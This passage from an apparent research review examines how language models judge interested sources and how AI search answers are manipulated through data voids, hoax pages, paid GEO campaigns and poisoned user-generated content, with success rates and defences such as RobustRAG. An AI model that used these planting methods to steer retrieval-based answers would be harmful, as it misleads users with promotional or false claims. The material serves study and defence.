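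All the models in these experiments date from early 2025 or earlier and are now several generations old. Newer ones may do better with advertisements. But *Under the Influence* (2026) found that six frontier models acted on malicious advice even though they could judge the adviser's intentions accurately.

### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Many documents don't mention any incentive and give only the author's name. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 models with publicly available parameters choose between two contradictory sources. They took fictional people, buildings, companies and other subjects from an existing dataset and made pairs of tables about them. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. The model had to choose between the versions in a multiple-choice question. Because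 the subjects were fictional, it couldn't answer from memory.

Schuster and colleagues showed each model the 7,440 pairs of tables first without sources and then with a source above each table. They measured the effect of the sources as the change in the probability that the model gives to one answer. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.65 when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the effect is 15 percentage points in favour of the agency. They showed every pair in both orders, because the order of the options often affects which one a model favours.

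Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with a named source to one without. They also all preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference. Nothing in the tables settled which was right, but when Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as an option, most models gave it a low probability.

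Repetition reversed the models' preference for a government source over a social media user. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting tables from the two sources, then showed the user's table twice. All 13 models switched to the user's version, and their preference shifted by an average of 30.0 points. The shift was 33.9 points when the two copies came from different users. When a single copy was attributed to both users, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government's table.

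The models responded strongly to repeated text and hardly at all to an additional source, which is nearly the reverse of how a careful reader should treat agreement. A seller whose claim appears in a report, a sales sheet and an advertisement would benefit from the repetition.

Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the extra copy, and also prompted it to consider credibility. In tests that set a government agency's table against one without a source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, though the preference for the government also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5. They note that the method may not work on realistic documents, where repeated claims rarely appear as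 identical tables.

### Is a fixed ranking of sources the same as vigilance?

None of the sources in this experiment had anything to gain from the answer. For example, an invented civil registry had no stake in an invented person's date of birth. The ranking therefore shows which kinds of source the models treat as generally credible. It is sensible for simple facts, since a registry is usually more reliable on dates of birth than a stranger on social media.

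A model that was vigilant about motives would change its ranking of sources with the question. A government is a good source on a citizen's date of birth but a much weaker one on whether its own soldiers fired first, and a fixed ranking treats the two claims alike. In the benchmark's terms, a fixed ranking gives each type of speaker one level of trust and leaves out R<sub>S</sub>, what the speaker gains from this particular answer.

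Ranking governments above social media users can favour the interested party. Suppose a city's water department is selling a surplus pump and describes it as sound, while the mechanic who used to maintain it writes on social media, under a username, that the seal leaks. The department wants the sale and the mechanic gains nothing, but a model that used this ranking would accept the department's description.

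The newspapers and agencies in the experiment were also made up, so the models could judge them only by how their names sounded. The models still gave them more credit than they gave individuals. An interested party with an official-sounding name might get the same credit.

Schuster and colleagues don't claim the ranking is correct. They write that no ranking of sources is right in every context, and that industries can capture or lobby institutions. They also mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, so an individual outranked a newspaper.

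Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably show how it will treat them. Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the models' choices between tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model significantly preferred one type of source when asked and the other when choosing between tables.

### What happens when documents carry author labels

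*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) measures how labels describing a document's author change a model's citations and answers. The researchers gave GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral a question and a set of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer, and asked for an answer with citations. Each document either had no label or was labelled as written by a human or a language model.

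Abolghasemi and colleagues measured what share of the citations pointed to the right document and how often the right document was cited at all. Adding labels changed these scores by 3% to 18%. The models favoured documents labelled "human", even when the label was false. In one set of tests, a language model had written the document with the answer and people had written the others. With correct labels, 45.4% of Llama 3's citations pointed to the right document. Swapping all the labels raised this to 57.2%.

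The labels affected which documents the models cited but hardly changed their answers. Llama 3 answered 73.0% of these questions correctly with true labels and 74.8% with false ones. Similarly, if the pump report were labelled "written by the seller", a model might cite it less often and still answer that the pump is sound. The experiment doesn't show whether this would happen, because its labels distinguished people from machines and gave no information about anyone's interests, and the models it used are old.

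### Charitable readings of other people's motives

When a text doesn't state an author's motive, the reader has to guess. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared the guesses of five models with those of 867 people. In the story they read, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either keeps quiet or reports the colleague to the hospital, the authorities or a newspaper. People and models rated the doctor's moral character and how far each of four motives explained his actions: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague.

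Most models broadly agreed with people about when the doctor's character deserved praise, but they rated his motives as kinder. On a six-point scale, they rated his concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did, his wish to harm 1.07 points lower, and his self-interest 0.91 points lower. When the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, people were more likely to suspect that he wanted to hurt his colleague and no more likely to credit him with concern for others. All five models rated his concern for others higher when he reported the fraud, and their ratings of his wish to harm changed little or inconsistently.

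*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found much the same. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more concerned for others, less selfish and less malicious than people did, though some of the differences were small.

Wu and Shi also used a similar story about an insurance employee and asked for explanations in free text. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B mentioned one in at most 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, it was 7% or less. The model could recognise a hostile motive but rarely suggested one unless the story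 included a reason for it.

The model may have suspected malice but learned in training not to mention it. To check, Wu and Shi used probes, simple statistical tools that estimate how strongly an idea is present in a model's internal activity. For self-interest and malice, the probe readings were as low as the ratings, so Wu and Shi found no sign of hidden suspicion. For duty and concern, the ratings were higher than the probe readings. This part of the study covered one model with 12 billion parameters, and a probe can miss information stored in a form it wasn't trained to detect.

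These results may not apply to sellers. A whistleblower is a sympathetic figure who often takes a personal risk, while people expect sellers to act in their own interest. Models also sometimes mention self-interest more often than people do. When the insurance employee kept quiet, all of Gemma's answers mentioned it, compared with 81% of people's. People's ratings can't be treated as the correct answers, because the characters are fictional and people may be too cynical. But if models infer a selfish motive only when the text gives a reason to, an interested author can avoid suspicion by leaving that reason out.

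### Long files and undeclared interests

None of these experiments tested anything like a seller's file, which may run to a hundred pages without mentioning that its author wants to sell the pump. Wu and colleagues' invented speakers had stated incentives, and their advertisements were short extracts from sponsored segments. Schuster and colleagues used small tables whose sources had no stake in the answer. Models did worse with longer transcripts, which suggests that they would also do worse with a long file, but results from 300 advertisements and three old models can't show how much worse.

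The experiments also leave open whether models give more weight to statements against the speaker's own interest. In Wu and colleagues' second and third experiments, every speaker recommended the product. A model that discounted a seller's admission of a fault as heavily as his praise would underuse some of the most useful evidence available.

Even a model that correctly identified every motive would have to adjust its beliefs by the right amount. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using biological data, where authors' motives weren't an issue. They showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 16 experimental results about a hypothesis and asked for the probability that it was true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, the models would have rated the true one more probable about three times in four.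 But their stated probabilities were so far off that, on a standard measure of accuracy, they did no better than a forecaster who always said 50%. The models also tended to change their estimates by more than the evidence justified.

Overreaction would be a particular problem with the seller's report, which justifies hardly any change in the model's estimate. To measure it, an experimenter would need reports by sellers and by neutral inspectors on machines in known condition. The experimenter would then record how far a model's estimate moved after each report, with and without the author's name.

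## What happens when companies and campaigns write for AI search?

In the experiments described so far, researchers picked the documents that models were given. On the web, anyone can publish a page, and a search system selects which pages a model reads. A pump manufacturer who knows that buyers consult chatbots can write pages for those chatbots to find.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is marketers' term for writing and placing web content so that AI systems retrieve and repeat it. It grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), the business of getting pages to the top of search results. GEO clients want to appear in the answer itself, rather than high in a list of links that readers can compare for themselves.

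GEO can be honest. A manufacturer that publishes accurate test results in a clear table helps a model answer correctly. But the maker of a bad pump can hire the same writers to produce an equally clear table.

### Why some questions are easy to capture

A data void is a question on which few independent documents exist, so whoever publishes first supplies the answer. Golebiewski and boyd first described data voids in ordinary search engines, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to chatbots. Voids can form around breaking news, new terms, old terms that reliable authors no longer use, unusual names for familiar ideas, and loaded questions that reliable authors have never addressed.

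Suppose a retrieval system gives the model up to five pages, picked at random from those that fit the question. If 200 independent pages fit and the seller adds one, his page has a 2.5% chance of reaching the model, alongside four others. If only two other pages fit, his is always included and is one of three the model receives. If no others fit, the model receives only his. Real systems don't pick at random, so a skilled writer can improve his chances on a topic with many pages, but the model will still receive other pages too.

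A void also lacks the objections that can warn readers about a false claim. Nobody has had a reason to object, so the lack of objections is almost no evidence that a claim is true.

A model's existing knowledge also affects how easily documents change its answers. In a *Wall Street Journal* column that Mint republished, the computer scientist Nick Koudas compares a model to a human expert, whose mind is harder to change on a subject she knows well. Consistent with this, Jeripity Venkata found that Claude gave up its earlier answers most often on the least-known subjects.

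Many ordinary products fall into a data void. Many pages explain how pumps wear out, but perhaps only the maker and a few dealers have written about a particular model, and only the seller about an individual pump of that model.

### Three hoaxes

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. Text in the training data can affect answers until the developer trains a new model, while retrieved text should eventually disappear from answers after the page is taken down.

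In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, which describes his own hoax that used retrieval (main passage quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Poisoning AI Training Data*). Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overview summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating his claim, but Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it.

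The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added the words "this is not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. The addition should have made no difference, because a hoaxer would write those words as readily as an honest author.

Despite Schneier's title, training almost certainly played no part, because developers don't train and release new models within a day of someone publishing a web page. The topic was also extremely obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no search interest in it.

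The SEO consultant Lily Ray describes a similar test from January 2026 in *The AI Slop Loop*. She posted an AI-written article on her blog about a fictitious Google core update, a broad change in how Google ranks pages. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real, repeated the pizza detail and linked it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it didn't match Google's official communications. Ray's blog was the only source, and the speed again suggests retrieval. She wondered whether her standing in the field had helped, but Germain's hoax also worked, and his site had very few visitors from search.

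Ray also found a case that nobody had staged. In 2025, an answer she got from the AI search engine Perplexity described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that had never taken place. The answer cited two SEO agencies' blogs, whose articles she judged to be AI-generated. She suspects that such sites copy each other. According to Ray, chatbots still describe the update months later. She thinks the story is now also in their training data, but the pages are still online, so retrieval alone could explain the answers.

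The route is less clear for bixonimania, an eye disease that the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises *Nature*'s April 2026 report on the case. In early 2024, the team posted two blog articles and two preprints (research papers that no reviewer has checked). By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the disease "relatively rare", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit.

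Mind Matters quotes *Nature* as saying that the systems began repeating the claim within weeks. That speed suggests they retrieved the claim rather than learned it in training, and Copilot was part of a search engine. But Osmanovic Thunström designed the test to show how training data shapes answers, and neither account establishes whether the chatbots had searched the web.

Some of the answers that mentioned the disease were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't name it. This makes the hoax more worrying than the hot-dog ranking, because an invented disease described only in the hoax documents can turn up in answers to questions that real patients ask.

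The papers also contained signs that they were fake, which a careful reader would have noticed. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up," and they included thanks to people at a *Star Trek* academy. But people missed these signs too. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers cited the preprints in a journal article, which the journal later retracted.

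These cases show that one author with a few pages can be enough to change an AI search answer, but not how often this happens. The testers picked questions that suited their tests, and failed hoaxes seldom make the news. Google made a related point when it told the BBC that hardly anyone would have searched for the hot-dog ranking.

### A trade in favourable answers

Businesses already pay optimisation firms, rather than AI companies, for this kind of influence. The column in Mint describes one such firm, First Page Sage, whose chief executive, Evan Bailyn, works for makers of specialised products such as industrial fittings and hot tubs. The firm places a statement praising the client on at least ten websites, most of which belong to other clients. A hot tub company that wants AI search to recommend it for sciatica might be described on all of them as "highest-rated for sciatica". These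 statements should count as one piece of evidence because they all come from the same source.

Bailyn, who sells the service, says that 44% of his clients' referrals from other sites and apps now come from AI. He also described failing to get ChatGPT to stop saying that one client was based in China, because major media had already reported it. "We can't fight against that," he said. This admission goes against his own interest, and it fits the idea that independent coverage protects an answer from influence by interested parties.

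Chinese media exposed a cruder version of the trade on 15 March 2026, the country's consumer rights day. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026; roughly, "The information contest behind an AI recommendation") recounts the main example. Someone entered a made-up smart wristband into a GEO system, which wrote several promotional articles about it and posted them online. Some AI platforms then included it in their answers when users asked which wristband to buy. In another case, a little-known liquor brand claimed on small websites that it had outscored China's most famous brands, and several platforms listed it among the country's top ten.

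The newspaper looked into the trade again in June and found that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Providers had changed their language and now offered "source management" or more accurate "brand cognition". They check their work by asking a chatbot the same question before and after publishing. If the brand appears only in the second answer, they consider the job basically done, regardless of the product's quality.

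Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a Chinese research institute, told the newspaper that people should not call every case "poisoning" and should first ask whether the problem arose when the model was trained or when it gathered material for an answer. He compared the trade to giving the model a doctored reference room rather than changing its mind. Wang Sheng, who works for the state news site People's Daily Online, added that a platform may collect a promotional article and still give it little weight.

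In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid a vendor $14 to promote a fictitious medical imaging method. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites, using accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, the chatbot Doubao was citing one of the posts and repeating invented details that no AI platform had mentioned before the purchase. This test of one purchase on one chatbot shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

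### How often do planted pages get through?

Guerra and colleagues ran a larger test. They invented 56 topics and published one page about each, such as a claim that small aircraft at a Singapore air show are always red. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers (31%), nearly always as a citation. The results depended heavily on where the page was:

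| Location of the planted page | Answers in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Established website | 101 of 180 (56%) |
| New website, submitted to Google by hand | 55 of 189 (29%) |
| New website, left for search engines to find | 0 of 135 |

Writing style mattered much less. Most of the pages had features that earlier studies had linked to more citations, such as statistics and an opening summary, but did no better than the ten without them. Ten pages may be too few to reveal a modest effect.

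Asking a sceptical question did little to keep the planted page out of answers. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when an answer cited or used the page, it included a warning or expressed doubt 41% of the time if the question was sceptical and 16% if it was neutral.

The study covers only people who already know the invented term or story and decide to look it up. It also has no comparison group of well-covered topics, which would have been hard to construct fairly, so it can't show how much easier it is to influence answers about topics with little coverage.

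Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on that point. In April 2026, they published articles about an invented concept, an invented product and a familiar matter of opinion on nine sites where ordinary users can post. They then questioned ten AI search platforms every day for a week. The rates in this table count only answers from the day a platform first cited one of the articles:

| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
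|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Matter of opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Across all three topics and the full week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The opinion topic probably did worse because many other pages already discussed it. But no other pages discussed the invented product, yet it reached no more platforms than the opinion did. The questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, which may have brought in pages about real products. Liu and colleagues point out that the topics differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

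Liu and colleagues also tried ten other invented topics, including foods, places and shops, with three posts about each. Nine of the ten reached at least one platform, and 32.4% of all answers cited a post, so the earlier result wasn't due to a lucky choice of concept.

As in Guerra and colleagues' study, location made a large difference. Liu and colleagues compared matching articles on sites that AI platforms often cite and sites they rarely cite. In all five pairs, the often-cited site produced the first visible effect. The best-performing rarely cited site needed 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got none within a week. Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days after the articles were deleted.

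Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations and found that, on average, ordinary users could post on about eight of the ten sites each AI search platform cited most. Some platforms also favoured their owners' sites. Baidu's chatbot Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites owned by or linked to Baidu, nearly 14 times the share those sites received on other platforms. Baidu may find its own pages easier to index, but it also gains when people visit them, so the company running the search can be an interested party too.

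### Comments on pages that agents keep finding

A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a long report from the results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that different searches often lead to the same few pages, so running many searches may not protect an agent from a single bad page. They gave agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

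Zhang and colleagues intercepted search results on their way to the open-source agents and added a short promotion for something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. They didn't post anything online. Adding as few as 13 words to one result led the agents to mention the invented name in 38% to 51% of the runs in which they received that result. They received it in 57% to 76% of runs, so the rate across all runs would be between 22% and 39%. When the agents read complete Reddit threads, where the promotion made up at most 4% of the text, they still mentioned the name in 30% to 53% of the runs in which they received it.

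The simulation leaves out Reddit's moderators, who might have deleted the comment, and other users, who might have mocked it. Moderators do face real attempts at manipulation. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that a biohacking forum banned discussion of peptides because sellers had posted so much disguised promotion. In one thread, an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and, after others had replied, added a link to the app shown in the screenshots. A moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post. Reddit told 404 Media that it has 20 years' experience of removing manipulated content and that such campaigns can backfire when users notice them.

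Zhang and colleagues also estimated the possible harm in a similar setting, using 460 high-risk questions about supplements adapted from Reddit forums. Altering one page led the agents to recommend a fake compound about 10% of the time.

### What would the true rate depend on?

All of these figures are success rates for planted content, not the share of real answers it affects. Suppose 1% of questions fall into data voids, interested parties have written for a tenth of those, and they succeed 31% of the time, as in Guerra and colleagues' test. Planted content would then affect about 0.03% of answers, which is rare for any one user but amounts to 310,000 answers in every billion. Nobody has reliable values for the first two numbers, and changing either by a factor of ten changes the result by the same factor.

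Many of the people who describe the problem also profit from it. Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, published a widely discussed test in December 2025. According to PPC Land, the company invented a maker of luxury paperweights, Xarumei, and asked eight AI systems 56 questions about it. Ahrefs then added an official FAQ to the brand's website and planted three conflicting false accounts elsewhere. It concluded that "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false."

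The results varied between systems. Two versions of ChatGPT cited the official page in 84% of their answers. Gemini's early answers questioned whether the company existed, but later ones presented a false account from the blogging site Medium as true. Perplexity and Grok repeated invented founders, cities and production figures. Claude repeatedly answered that the brand didn't exist and received a perfect score for scepticism, but it never read the brand's website. A system can therefore avoid repeating a hoax without evaluating any source well, which may also explain why Claude didn't repeat Germain's ranking.

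The Medium article first correctly debunked some of the other false claims, then added false claims of its own. The accurate corrections made the article more credible, as the seller's concession about the scratched casing did for the seller, and several systems accepted the new false claims.

Roger Montti, who writes for *Search Engine Journal*, objected that the test couldn't compare truth with lies. Ahrefs had made up the brand, so its official page was no more authoritative than the other pages. Ahrefs also mostly declined to give details on that page, while the false accounts included them. And 49 of the 56 questions were leading. One, about the defect rate of Xarumei's paperweights, assumed that the company exists and its products have defects. These objections refute Ahrefs' headline claim. The test still suggests that some systems will repeat another source's answer when the official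 source declines to give one. If a pump maker won't publish its failure rates, a chatbot may quote a figure invented by a rival.

Websites linked to the Kremlin have turned up in the answers of several popular chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues, whose research Guerra and colleagues cite, attribute this to data voids rather than to propagandists publishing so much that their pages crowd out everything else.

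If volume were the cause, the sites should also appear in answers about well-covered events. If voids are the cause, they should appear mainly when someone asks about a story that only they have published, and one good article on that story could do more than deleting a thousand copies of the propaganda. An audit's results therefore depend heavily on its questions. An auditor who asks only about false stories from one network will find a much higher rate than one who asks what ordinary people ask about the war in Ukraine, though each figure is correct for the questions asked.

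### What the companies say they do

In 2026, Google changed its spam policy to state that manipulating AI search answers breaks its rules. According to India TV, relaying a BBC report, Google calls this a clarification of existing rules, while outside experts expect tougher enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't comment to the BBC on their own measures. *User First Intelligence* (2026) records that Google's status page also lists a spam update from 18 to 21 August, but the listing doesn't show that the update enforced the new wording.

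Google has also told the BBC that it is working to stop AI Overviews from appearing when a question falls into a data void. This would address the hoaxes directly, because a reader who gets only a list of links can see how few pages there are. Ray replies that the product had already been running for two years when Google said this.

OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that it takes steps to detect and disrupt sources with low credibility or suspected links to covert influence campaigns. Ray saw something similar when she asked the paid version of ChatGPT about a real Google update. It added the names of two recognised experts to its search and looked specifically for their pages. She considers the free version less reliable, and estimates that about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users have only the free version.

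China's internet regulator has targeted "AI data poisoning" in an enforcement campaign. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek now ranks its sources. The top tier includes government websites, reports from authoritative institutions, central state media and brands' registered official websites. Licensed local and trade media come next, and DeepSeek treats accounts without a news licence as high-risk. This ranking would probably have kept out the wristband, but like other fixed rankings, it puts a manufacturer's claims about its own products and a government's claims about its own conduct in the top tier. People in the news industry have also called for a list of approved sources, which would benefit established media.

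None of these statements includes a figure for how much planted content still gets through, and the companies making them want users to trust their products. Enforcement is also difficult. Liu and colleagues note that a cited page doesn't show who paid for it, and that ordinary marketing can look identical. Lian adds that each article in a campaign may look harmless by itself, and that a chatbot's answer can change from day to day, which makes evidence hard to collect. No spam rule forbids a manufacturer to praise its pump on its own website, and if nobody else has written about that pump, a chatbot may have nothing else to cite.

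## Can the retrieval system screen out or reweight interested sources?

The search companies have published few details of how they keep planted pages out of answers, but researchers have described several defences more fully. These work on the documents before or while the model answers, so most of them don't rely on the model noticing an author's motive. Researchers designed them mostly to stop attackers who plant false documents, which isn't quite the same problem as a seller praising his own product.

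### Background checks on publishers

A system can check who publishes a page before relying on it. Schlichtkrull proposed giving the model a short "media background check" with each retrieved document, and collected 6,709 such reports from Media Bias / Fact Check, a volunteer-run website. The reports describe a publisher's owners, funding, purpose, known biases and record with fact-checkers.

Volunteers can't cover every website, so Schlichtkrull also had language models write the reports. The system runs the same seven Google searches on every publisher, extracts answers from the results, and has a model write a report from them. With GPT-3.5, these reports contained 26.1% of the facts in the volunteers' versions, compared with 22.7% when the model wrote without the search results. The automatic scoring was imperfect, since even the volunteers' reports scored only 84.1% when compared with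 themselves. The generated reports most often left out names, such as the editor's, and fact-checks that the publisher had failed.

Even these incomplete reports seemed to help. GPT-4 answered questions about controversial topics and known misinformation from one web page at a time, with and without a report on the publisher. Eleven researchers compared the answers, preferring the one written with the report in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one written without it in 26. They also rated how misled they would feel on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.57 with the report and 2.58 without it. However, they were judging which answer they liked, not whether it was correct. They were much more evenly divided on which answer gave a better understanding of the topic (69 to 56, with 95 ties).

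A general report on a source can miss an interest that arises only on some questions, such as a safety regulator's interest in defending its own approvals. Unlike a single trust score, a written report can at least include such exceptions. Some of the volunteers' reports warn that a source is unreliable on one subject, such as health care or news about a particular advertiser. But somebody must already have noticed the problem, and the seven standard searches don't take the user's question into account.

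Coverage is another limitation. Of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's tests with people, the volunteers had reports on 29, and nine of those were incomplete or lacked crucial information. Pump dealers are much more obscure than news sites, and a search for a small dealer's background would mostly find what the dealer has written about himself. Schlichtkrull suggests recovering missing names by paying more attention to "about" pages, but publishers write those pages themselves. Schlichtkrull also acknowledges that the sources used in a background check may themselves need checking.

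### Votes weighted by past agreement

A system can also estimate a source's reliability without looking up anyone's background, by checking how often the source agrees with others. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage method for doing this.

In the first stage, the system prepares a set of factual questions and has a model answer each one separately from each source's documents. If a source has nothing relevant, the model replies "I don't know". The system then repeats two steps until the results settle:

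1. It takes a vote on each question, in which every source has the same weight at first. The winning answer counts as correct.
2. It calculates w, the share of a source's answers that match the winners, and gives that source a new weight of Nw − 1, where N is the number of possible answers.

A source that agrees with the winners no more often than random guessing would (w = 1/N) gets a weight of zero. In the second stage, when a user asks a question, the system takes a weighted vote among the most reliable sources that have relevant information.

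In one test, Hwang and colleagues created nine artificial sources, some of which were right 90% of the time and the others 10%. An unweighted vote became much less accurate once more than four sources were unreliable, while the weighted vote lost little accuracy. With 1,000 sources, using only the four most reliable relevant ones cut the amount of text the model processed by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

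They also tried to estimate the reliability of real people. The system turned claims by two politicians and posts by a social media account into yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in Google News.

| Source | Claims checked | Share actually true | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 |
| Social media account | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 |

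These are good estimates, but the politicians' claims came from a fact-checking site and had received a lot of coverage. The search results may have included the fact-checkers' verdicts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare.

A truthful minority can win the vote if the unreliable sources give different wrong answers, because their votes are split. But people who sell the same pump tend to give the same wrong answer. Suppose five dealers and four independent reviewers answer ten questions about it. They agree on six, and on the other four the dealers all give the answer that helps sales. The dealers win the first vote 5 to 4 on each disputed question, so they score 10 out of 10 and the reviewers score 6. If N is 9, each dealer's weight becomes 8 and each reviewer's becomes 4.4. The dealers now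 win each disputed question 40 to 17.6, so the procedure has enlarged their narrow majority.

Copying inflates a majority in the same way. Schlichtkrull notes that database researchers described this "copying problem" in 2009.

Even when most sources are honest, a source's average accuracy can fail to reveal that it misleads where it has an interest. A manufacturer that answers 196 of 200 test questions correctly, and misleads only on the four about its own defects, scores 0.98. The system then gives it almost full weight on the next question about a defect, when it may be the only source with an answer.

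A single weight for each source also treats admissions and praise alike. In the earlier example, the neutral inspector is right about 92.5% of pumps and the seller about 54%. With two possible answers, the formula gives them weights of 0.85 and 0.08, so the seller's vote counts about 9% as much as the inspector's, whatever he reports. For independent reports, the correct weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios:

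| Report | Weight from overall reliability | Log of the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports "sound" | 0.85 | 2.25 |
| Seller reports "sound" | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Inspector reports "faulty" | 0.85 | 2.89 |
| Seller reports "faulty" | 0.08 | 1.61 |

By this measure, the seller's report of "sound" should get 4% of the inspector's weight, and his report of "faulty" should get 56%. A system that learned only his overall reliability would give almost no weight to his admissions of faults.

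### Answering from each document separately

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the documents together, so one of them can affect how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. This limits how much a small number of planted passages can change the final answer, without estimating any source's reliability.

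Suppose the system retrieves ten documents about a pump, the model answers from each one separately, and the majority answer wins. Seven documents yield "faulty" and three yield "sound". The seller then publishes a new page that yields "sound" and enters the top ten. In the worst case for the buyer, it displaces one of the seven "faulty" pages, and "faulty" still wins 6 to 4. If two such pages displace "faulty" pages, the vote is tied 5 to 5.

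In general, k planted documents can reduce a lead by at most 2k votes, so they can't change the winner if the lead is larger than that. This holds whatever the planted documents contain and however much their author knows about the system. But if the original seven documents were wrong, the system will reliably give the wrong answer.

Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers to the same question can be worded differently. For these, one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It then prompts the model to answer from the most common keywords, without the documents.

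Xiang and colleagues tested a defence called RobustRAG, measuring how often its answers were correct and provably safe from any single planted passage among ten. They were for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and for 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Ordinary RAG has no such guarantee for any question. When they planted false passages for the short-answer questions, the models gave the attacker's answer in 37% to 80% of cases with ordinary RAG and 3% to 15% with RobustRAG. RobustRAG made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower and, on short questions with no attack, reduced accuracy by at most seven percentage points.

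Separating documents also prevents the model from combining them. If a log gives a pump's vibration reading and the manual gives the permitted limit, the model needs both to find the fault. It should answer "I don't know" if it reads only one. The system can group a few passages together instead, but then a planted passage spoils a larger share of the answers. With ten passages, it spoils one answer in ten if the model reads each passage separately, and one in four if the model reads them in groups of three.

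As expected, the guarantee disappeared when half of the passages were hostile. Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody could do better, because even a person can't answer accurately from the passages alone unless the useful honest ones outnumber the hostile ones. That is true only if the reader knows nothing about who wrote them. Suppose one neutral inspector reports that a pump is faulty, and its five co-owners, who inspected it separately, call it sound. A vote goes 5 to 1 for "sound". But a reader who knows who wrote each report can give the inspector's a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of a fault and the owners' five together a ratio of only 1.5 against it, which makes the probability of a fault 0.92.

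Even the smaller claim fails in a data void, where few pages cover a topic. If only three pages about a pump exist and the seller wrote two of them, a majority vote among the pages will favor the seller's account.

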